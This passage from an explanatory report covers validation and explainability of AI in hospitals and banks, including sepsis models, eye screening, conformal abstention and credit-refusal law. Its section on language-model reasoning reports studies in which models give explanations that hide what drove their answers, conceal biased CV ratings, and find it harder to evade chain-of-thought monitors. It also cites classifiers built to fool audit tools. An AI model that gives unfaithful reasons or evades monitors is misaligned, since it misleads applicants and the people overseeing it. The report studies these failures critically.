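The guarantee depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any particular result. Suppose a new clinic uses a template that makes urgent letters look routine. The model might give "routine" a probability of 0.95 on a letter that is really urgent, so the correct label, "urgent", gets a score of 0.95 and the software discards that label. If this happens to three in ten of the clinic's letters, the error rate there is 30%. The sets will be as short as before and suggest as much confidence, because nobody can calculate the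 correct label's score until a consultant has read the letter.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average. If only 2% of letters are urgent, the software could drop the correct label from every urgent letter and still meet the target. The hospital can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold from 99 urgent letters. The result also depends on which 99 letters the hospital picks, and the true long-run figure for one set will usually be between 83% and 95%. More calibration letters would narrow that range.

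### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In the independent test mentioned earlier, University of Michigan researchers ran the model on their own hospital's patients from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of only 0.63.

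According to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalizations. The Epic Sepsis Model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it sent alerts for 18% of hospitalizations. About one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged a patient whom a clinician had missed in only 7% of sepsis cases, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

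Moving the model to new patients was only part of the problem. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment. But performance also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The software produced scores in the same form at all these hospitals, so staff could not tell from the screen how well the model worked at their own.

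Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

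| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Even after retraining on local patients, the same score meant different things at different hospitals, so each hospital has to set its own threshold.

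The last row of the table shows the effect of an input-quality gate. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients may have been too obviously ill on arrival to need an alert, but a hospital should still count them.

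The gate does not reduce false alarms. The model produces scores every 15 minutes. With alerts counted at that interval, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

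IDx-DR has a much narrower intended use than the Epic model, which scores nearly every adult patient in a hospital. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes it under its current name, LumineticsCore.

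Before the diagnostic model runs, an operator takes four photographs, and a separate model checks within seconds whether they are good enough. If they aren't, it identifies whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils. Once the photographs pass, the diagnostic model outputs either that it detected more than mild disease or that it did not.

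Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it under realistic conditions. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where existing staff ran the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images of each patient's eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them without using the system. (Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR.)

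| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| Patients who got a result | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | – |

The system's sensitivity in the trial was about 87%, which was above its target, but the confidence interval extended below the target. An almost identical system had reached 97% in a laboratory study. The researchers attribute the drop to less experienced photographers, a stricter reference standard and a more representative group of patients. A hospital relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 cases in 100, but the trial's figure implies about 13.

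The image-quality check rejected images from 33 patients whose eyes the reading centre could grade. Ten of these patients had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the other patients. A clinic that treated "insufficient image quality" as a negative result would therefore send some people with the disease home untreated, so patients who get this result need an appointment with a specialist.

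Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The system returned "not detected" for six of them. This was not an error, because its labels cover only diabetic disease, but a patient may take the result to mean "your eyes are healthy". A clinic can prevent this misunderstanding with a sentence on the results sheet saying that the system does not check for other diseases.

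When the manufacturer adapted the system for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and captures less of the retina, it tested the system again instead of assuming that the old results still applied. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study, conducted at eight primary care sites in 2023, with its tests and outcomes registered in advance.

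A strict check on image quality can burden patients. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that a retinopathy system in 11 Thai clinics rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade in its first six months. Nurses often could not darken the rooms where they took the photographs, and the system rejected some images in which the nurses could see signs of disease. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work.

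The 21% is a share of images and the 4% in the American trial is a share of patients after repeated attempts, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the Thai gate protected patients from wrong diagnoses by giving many of them no diagnosis. An unnecessary rejection is another type of error in the formula for expected harm. A clinic can estimate how often unnecessary rejections will happen by photographing a few dozen patients in its own rooms before it buys the system.

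### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" label

An unfamiliar patient is harder to define than a blurred image. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, checks whether the patient's data is unlike its training data every time it calculates a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains the method.

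A neural network reduces each patient's vital signs, blood tests and other data to a short list of numbers. The developers chose two collections of these lists from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it, leaving out examples with too much missing data or very wrong predictions. The software measures how similar a new patient's list is to those in each collection, then calculates what share of the collection's examples are at least as unusual as the new patient. If the share is below 5%, such as 40 out of 1,000 examples, the patient does not fit that collection. If a patient fits neither collection, the software returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

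The referral example used conformal prediction to decide which labels to keep, assuming that new cases were like old ones. This test uses conformal prediction to check that assumption. It cannot detect every shift, because a patient can resemble past patients on all the measurements and still have a different outcome.

Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER at San Diego and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. It marked about 20% of hourly predictions as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. For a median of 1.1% of septic patients, it rejected every prediction in the period before sepsis. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that would reduce false alarms from about six an hour to fewer than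 one. COMPOSER also handles old measurements differently from the ordinary network, so rejecting indeterminate predictions may not account for the whole improvement.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest sorting such results by cause, so that a patient with many missing measurements gets more blood tests. Without such guidance, a busy nurse may treat "indeterminate" as "low risk".

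*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the care and outcomes of 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments during the 705 days before COMPOSER was introduced and the 145 days after. Afterwards, 9.5% of these patients died in hospital, while a statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. This is a relative fall of 17%, or 22 fewer deaths in five months. Patients also received the full recommended treatment in 53% of cases, compared with an expected 48%.

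The result is encouraging but uncertain. Before COMPOSER, 10.3% of patients died, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The difference was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study had no control group and did not look at patients without sepsis who may have received unnecessary antibiotics. It also could not separate the effect of abstention from that of the alerts themselves. (In a later version, which *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes, a language model examines uncertain cases.)

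### How often general models guess

A general model can say in plain language that it won't answer a question, and an organization can instruct it to do so, but whether it does depends heavily on the model. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with difficult factual questions on subjects such as health, law and business. It calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 100% would mean that the model always guessed when it did not know.

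| Model | Measured in 2026 | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) provides the figures for the two OpenAI models and ranks Astra second among all models for factual knowledge. So a model can rank high for factual knowledge and still guess often. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

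The choice between a knowledgeable model and a cautious one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If a refusal does no harm, Carbon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and in most medical uses a wrong answer does much more harm than that.

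Models guess partly because of how developers test them. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question. When the company introduced its own test in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

These rates are for factual questions without documents to consult. They do not measure how often a model will decline to assess an unfamiliar scan, or how it will behave when the hospital supplies the patient's file, so an organization has to test both on its own task.

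A consistency threshold is not a reliable safeguard. In the radiology experiment by Wind and colleagues, referring questions to a person when the model's consistency was below 80% would have stopped only about a third of the high-risk errors, and fewer than a quarter after a multi-step search.

### A test plan

Before launch, the hospital with the referral letters should test both models on sets of letters that differ from its usual ones in known ways. The limits in this table are examples, and the hospital should set its own in advance.

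| Test set | How to collect it | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Another site | 100 urgent letters and several hundred routine ones from a clinic that supplied no training data | Fewer than 88 urgent letters caught or passed to a person |
| New equipment | 500 existing letters, scanned again on the new machine | The label changes on more than 5 |
| Small groups | At least 100 urgent letters about patients who need an interpreter, from older files if necessary | Fewer than 88 caught or passed to a person |
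| Damaged inputs | 300 letters with a missing page or a page about another patient | Any letter labelled without a warning |
| Outside the intended use | 300 invoices, complaints and letters for other departments | Any document labelled "urgent" or "routine" |

The figure of 88 comes from a requirement to catch at least 80% of urgent letters. If a model catches 88 of 100, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 80%. If it catches 85, the true catch rate may well be below 80%, so the hospital has not shown that the model is safe enough. For the last two sets, even one failure in 300 documents means the hospital can't claim that the true failure rate is below 1%.

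The plan also needs to limit how often the model can abstain, or a model could pass by sending every letter to the consultants. If the consultants have time to read only 15% of the letters, a model that refers 30% of the new clinic's letters to them has failed at that clinic, even if every label it gives is correct. The hospital should also check how quickly someone reads the referred letters, because an urgent letter that waits a week in a queue marked "uncertain" is effectively missed.

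A general model needs one more test set if it also answers questions about the letters. The hospital can write 300 questions that the letters do not answer, such as what dose a patient takes when the letter only names the drug, and count how often the model supplies an answer. The hospital should ask each question several times, using the exact model version and instructions it plans to launch.

A model that fails on one set of letters may still be usable elsewhere. If the failures come from one clinic's letters, the hospital can exclude that clinic from the intended use, or ask the developers to retrain the model or recalibrate its threshold on that clinic's letters. After retraining or recalibration, the hospital has to repeat the test with new letters, because the developers will have used the old ones to fix the fault.

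## Checking whether a decision can be explained, reproduced and validated

A bank that refuses a loan may have to defend the decision a year later to the applicant, an auditor or a court. Good test results across thousands of cases are of limited help in defending that one decision.

### Four questions an auditor may ask

An auditor who asks for someone to "explain the model" may want a demonstration that the software gives the same output for the same input, the reasons for one decision, a record of the version that made it, or evidence that the method is sound. Validation provides this last kind of evidence through independent checks that a model is well designed and performs as claimed for its intended use.

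A system can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A rule that refuses every applicant born on a Tuesday is useless, even though it takes one sentence to explain, gives the same answer each time and never changes version. The Swedish mammography model is supported by a large randomized trial, but nobody can fully explain why it gave a particular image a high score.

| | Same output from the same input | Reasons for one decision | Evidence that the method is sound | Record of versions |
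|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Yes, and anyone can redo the sum | Points lost on each factor | Tests on past cases, and experts can question every weight | A dated page of points |
| Boosted trees | Yes, with the saved model and software | Estimates of each factor's share of the score | Tests on past cases, and checks on how each factor affects the score | A saved file |
| Image network | Almost always, with the same file and hardware | A heatmap, which may mislead | Tests on labelled images, and sometimes trials | A saved file and the image settings |
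| Hosted general model | Not guaranteed | Written reasons that may not match what drove the answer | Tests of its behaviour on the task | The supplier keeps the model, and the buyer can log only its name and inputs |

Developers can set a general model to always choose the most likely next text fragment, rather than pick randomly among likely ones, but a hosted model's answers may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

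The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely fragments the model chooses. When He rewrote the relevant software so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly.

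A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can stop the model's output from varying between runs on the same input, and it can keep the exact version. A bank that rents a model usually can't do either. A one-word label leaves less room for variation than a long answer, but a borderline applicant could still get a different decision on a second run.

A log helps an auditor check a decision, provided it records the model's version name, the full instructions, the settings and any documents the software looked up. But a log records only the answer the model gave in the actual case. To find out whether a bank would have approved an applicant with one late payment instead of two, the auditor has to run the same version of the model again, and whether that version is still available depends on the bank's contract with the model's provider.

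### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit must be specific and include the main reasons. The lender cannot just tell an applicant that she did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

Under the official interpretation of the rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

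The CFPB once went further, in two circulars from 2022 and 2023 on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) describes the notices as a way to detect discrimination and to help people correct lenders' mistakes or improve their credit. In one of its examples, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), a law firm's summary, the CFPB considered "purchasing history" too vague a reason and expected details such as the type of shop or goods.

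The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. The duty still stands because the Act and Regulation B carry the weight of law. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* points out that the withdrawn documents never did. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) add that companies that ignore the law still risk private lawsuits.

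The withdrawal mainly makes it less clear how much detail a lender has to give. A bank can no longer look up the CFPB's view that "purchasing history" is too vague. It has only the word "specific" and examples such as "length of residence", which suggest that a short label can be enough. Regulation B also includes sample refusal forms, and proper use of certain forms satisfies the duty, according to the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to rely on the forms' listed reasons when none of them was the real one. The same follows from the official interpretation, because a ticked box that does not match the real reason is inaccurate.

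Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that a lender should not use a model that cannot supply specific and accurate reasons. It says a CFPB report from winter 2025 found that AI credit models were producing refusals that lenders could not explain as the law requires.

A lender can give accurate reasons for refusing loans and still lend unfairly. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts Attorney General. According to Better Markets, Earnest's model used the loan default rates of applicants' colleges, which penalized graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores. Earnest could have truthfully named this factor in every refusal letter, but someone would still have had to compare refusals across groups to find the pattern.

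Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. Better Markets reports that the CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 to stop people from suing lenders on this basis. Other regulators remain concerned about the proxies. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

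From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show rejected applicants all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A bank using a scorecard would have to show an applicant only a handful of figures, but a bank using a general model that reads the whole application file might have to show the whole file, which would tell the applicant very little about what mattered.

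### From scorecard points to stated reasons

Suppose a bank's scorecard has five factors and a pass mark of 220 points. An applicant scores 165, so the bank rejects her application.

| Factor | Applicant | Her points | Average among applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 2 | 35 | 60 | 25 |
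| Age of oldest account | 2 years | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Applications for credit in the past six months | 1 | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 18% | 45 | 35 | −10 |
| Total | | 165 | 225 | 60 |

Under the CFPB's interpretation, the bank may choose reasons this way, by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who narrowly passed. Her letter would list high card balances relative to her limits, late payments and a short credit history. It would omit the other two factors because she did better on them than the comparison group.

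The bank may instead compare her with all applicants. If they average 60 points for card use and 80 for late payments, her shortfalls are 40 and 45, and late payments become the first reason. Both methods are lawful. So even a scorecard's reasons depend partly on the comparison group, although anyone with the scorecard and the application can check them in a minute.

The scorecard also shows what would have changed the result. If using less than 10% of her card limits earns 75 points, paying her balances down to that level would have raised her total to exactly 220. Regulation B does not require the bank to tell her this, but it is probably what she most wants to know.

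### Dividing up the score of boosted trees

Boosted trees don't assign separate points to each factor. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a fact sheet from a research centre on financial technology, explains that machine-learning models can capture relationships that depend on context. For example, two late payments may matter little for someone with low card balances but a lot for someone whose cards are nearly full. This can make predictions more accurate, but it means no single number describes the effect of a late payment.

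Banks therefore use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing winnings among players who earned them together. The software starts from the model's average prediction, adds the applicant's details one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. These changes depend on the order in which the details are added, so the software averages them over every possible order.

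Here is an invented example with two details.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Her cards are nearly full | 14% |
| She has made two late payments | 12% |
| Both | 26% |

If the software reveals the cards first, the cards add 4 percentage points and the late payments add 12. If it reveals the late payments first, the late payments add 2 points and the cards add 14. Averaged over the two orders, the cards account for 9 points and the late payments for 7, which add up to the 16-point difference between her risk and the average. A model with 15 factors has about 1.3 trillion possible orders, but Lundberg and colleagues later found a much faster way to calculate the exact averages for decision trees.

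Although the amounts always add up, they are less reliable than scorecard points. When a model needs a value for every factor, the software can't leave one out, so it substitutes values from other customers. This can create impossible customers, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old mortgage. Some versions of SHAP avoid such combinations, but they can attribute part of a score to a factor the model never uses because it is correlated with one the model does use.

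An explanation can also omit an important factor when it is split across several similar measures. Suppose late payments add 7 points to an applicant's risk, three unrelated factors add 4 points each, and five different measures of card debt add 3 points each. A letter that lists the four largest factors would not mention card debt, even though it adds 15 points in total, more than anything else. The bank can prevent this by adding up the points from related measures before it ranks the factors.

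The applicant also can't tell from the amounts what to change. In the two-detail example, the cards account for 9 points, but ordinary card balances would lower her risk by about 14 points, from 26% to 12%.

A dishonest lender could design a model to mislead the auditor. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases that some attribution methods create. The methods then often ranked a harmless factor as the most important. The attack worked on versions of these methods that test a model without access to its internals, so an auditor is better protected if the lender hands over the model itself.

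A bank can avoid much of this trouble by limiting the model during training. It can require that an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk and stop factors from interacting. Amsterdam chose a model of this kind, an explainable boosting machine, for Smart Check.

For an image network, the usual form of attribution is a heatmap that highlights the parts of the picture that affected the score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several such methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. Some methods produced almost the same heatmap as before, so they were mostly tracing edges in the picture. Other methods passed. Even an accurate heatmap shows only which areas affected the score, so a radiologist still has to work out what the network detected there.

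### Does a language model's reasoning match what drove its answer?

Regulation B requires a refusal letter to name the factors that actually led to the refusal. A general model can produce a well-written letter for any applicant, whether or not it names those factors. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. They test this by adding information to the input that influences the model's answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions that information.

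*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes a test of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude several worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

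Newer models that reason at length before answering did better, but their explanations were still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor thought the answer was "C". When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so even a detailed explanation can omit what influenced the answer.

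The experiment closest to a credit decision concerns hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several commercial and open-weight models to assess CVs that differed only in details suggesting race or gender. When the request included realistic information about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. A lender that relied on such reasoning to explain its decisions would give applicants plausible reasons without learning that their names had played a part.

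Some evidence does support using a model's written reasoning to check its decisions. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from text that only justifies the answer. When a task was so hard that the model had to work through it in writing, the text was much more informative, and models had difficulty hiding what they were doing. This is encouraging for complicated calculations, but a model can judge an ordinary loan application without writing anything down, so its explanation could easily be a justification after the fact.

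All these models now have successors, which may be more faithful. A bank would still have to show this for its own decisions, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons for each applicant.

A bank can test a model's explanation by changing the input. If the model refuses an applicant and cites her card balances, the bank can lower the balances in the file, run the model again and see whether the refusal stands. To rank five facts with the Shapley method, it would need to run all 32 combinations of them, or 320 runs if it repeats each one ten times to allow for random variation. That is practical for one disputed loan. But a general model takes text as input, and the same fact may appear in several places. Someone who deletes the late payments from a table may leave in a letter that apologizes for them.

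### Two tracks of bank supervision

From 2011 to 2026, American banks validated their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (OCC Bulletin 2026-13), covers conventional models such as scorecards and boosted trees. Among other topics, it addresses whether a model's concept is sound and how its outputs compare with real outcomes. The bulletin also rescinded a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models.

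Bulletin 2026-13 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* defends part of this change. It argues that SR 11-7 suited statistical models that always give the same output for the same input, and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption. But it also warns that removing a framework without replacing it is risky. Better Markets objected in August that the exclusion left banks to govern their least understood systems themselves.

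The OCC filled some of the gap on 4 November with a second document, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54. The title is misleading because, following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. A footnote refers examiners to the April guidance for conventional models and describes the new framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

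The framework has sixteen components, including testing, documentation and human control. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying a system by those consequences, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

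That example counts against the rule that simpler systems are safer. It also shows a gap between the two documents. A program that follows fixed rules is not a "model" under the April guidance, however much money it can move, so a bank that uses only that definition to sort its software could miss one of its riskiest systems.

Under the framework, some familiar validation methods need to change. Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that a bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks when a model gives varying answers or its supplier continually updates it. Before launch, the bank may document what the system is and is not designed to do, who may use it and which data it can reach. According to the framework, the technology does not change a bank's legal obligations but can make an outcome harder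 to explain.

The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and sets no requirements for banks, which don't have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC still expects banks to operate safely and obey the law.

Better Markets thinks the OCC's AI framework for banks is too weak. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and so leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group also objects that the framework omits the principle that a bank's board is ultimately responsible for its risks. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework does discuss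 boards, but describes only what they may do.

The fair lending objection is more serious. Reminding examiners that existing law applies does not help them decide whether a language model's stated reasons are accurate, and the CFPB has withdrawn the circulars that dealt most directly with the subject. State regulators may help. According to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), they published material in September on how their examiners may assess AI, including generative AI.

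Two banks can now make the same lending decision under different guidance. If one uses boosted trees and the other a restricted general model, only the first has guidance from all three federal agencies written for its type of model. Both banks have the same duty to give applicants accurate reasons.

### Medical devices and their intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for a stated purpose and group of patients, based on evidence for that purpose. For example, it authorized the eye-screening system IDx-DR only to detect diabetic retinopathy. A company that wanted to sell the same software to detect glaucoma would need a new authorization.

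The FDA can accept a device that uses an image network that cannot explain its outputs, if the manufacturer shows that the network performs well enough for its intended use. A later change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review, unless the FDA has already approved a plan describing the change and how the manufacturer will test it.

This system suits narrow models because a manufacturer can test one output on one group of patients against one reference standard. It is much harder to write an intended use for a model that will answer any question, and harder still to produce evidence for everything that use covers.

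By 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices with AI, most of them for medical images. It said in 2023 and again in 2024 that none of the devices it had authorized was powered by a large language model. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, it had not authorized any generative AI device for that use. The agency has said it plans to mark devices that use language models in its public list. A hospital can check the list to see whether a product is authorized, and then check whether the authorization covers the version and use the supplier is offering.

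Many language-model products reach doctors without FDA authorization. A 2016 US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach, for instance towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

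As a result, a narrow model that reads X-rays may need an FDA review while a chatbot that discusses treatment with doctors does not. A chatbot's lack of authorization therefore means only that the FDA hasn't checked whether it is safe. The exemption also depends on a clinician being able to see why the software made its recommendation. Links to published guidelines can meet that need, but a paragraph of the model's own reasoning may not, given the research on whether such explanations reflect how a model reached its answer.

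### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. An interpretable model is one whose workings people can follow directly, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules. Rudin argues that organizations should stop looking for better explanations of black box models.

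Her first argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, applicants cannot know whether it is wrong for them.

Rudin also argues that a model need not be complex to be accurate. When data consist of a few meaningful factors, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that can draw on more than 130 factors. Three rules generated by an algorithm, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately. Rudin adds that complicated inputs make typing errors more likely, and that these are hard to notice when nobody can follow the calculation.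 She cites a prisoner who was apparently refused parole because of a mistake in his COMPAS data.

Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strong for credit. Lenders already use tables of meaningful factors, and the law requires them to give reasons, which a scorecard supplies exactly. But the argument also counts against many narrow models, because boosted-tree models with hundreds of trees and image networks are black boxes by Rudin's standard. An organization that chooses a narrow model for transparency therefore needs an interpretable one.

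Images are a harder case for Rudin's position because a single pixel means nothing by itself. She and her colleagues have built networks that justify a label by comparing parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data. These networks are promising, but the narrow model with the best evidence from ordinary care, the one tested in the Swedish mammography trial, is opaque.

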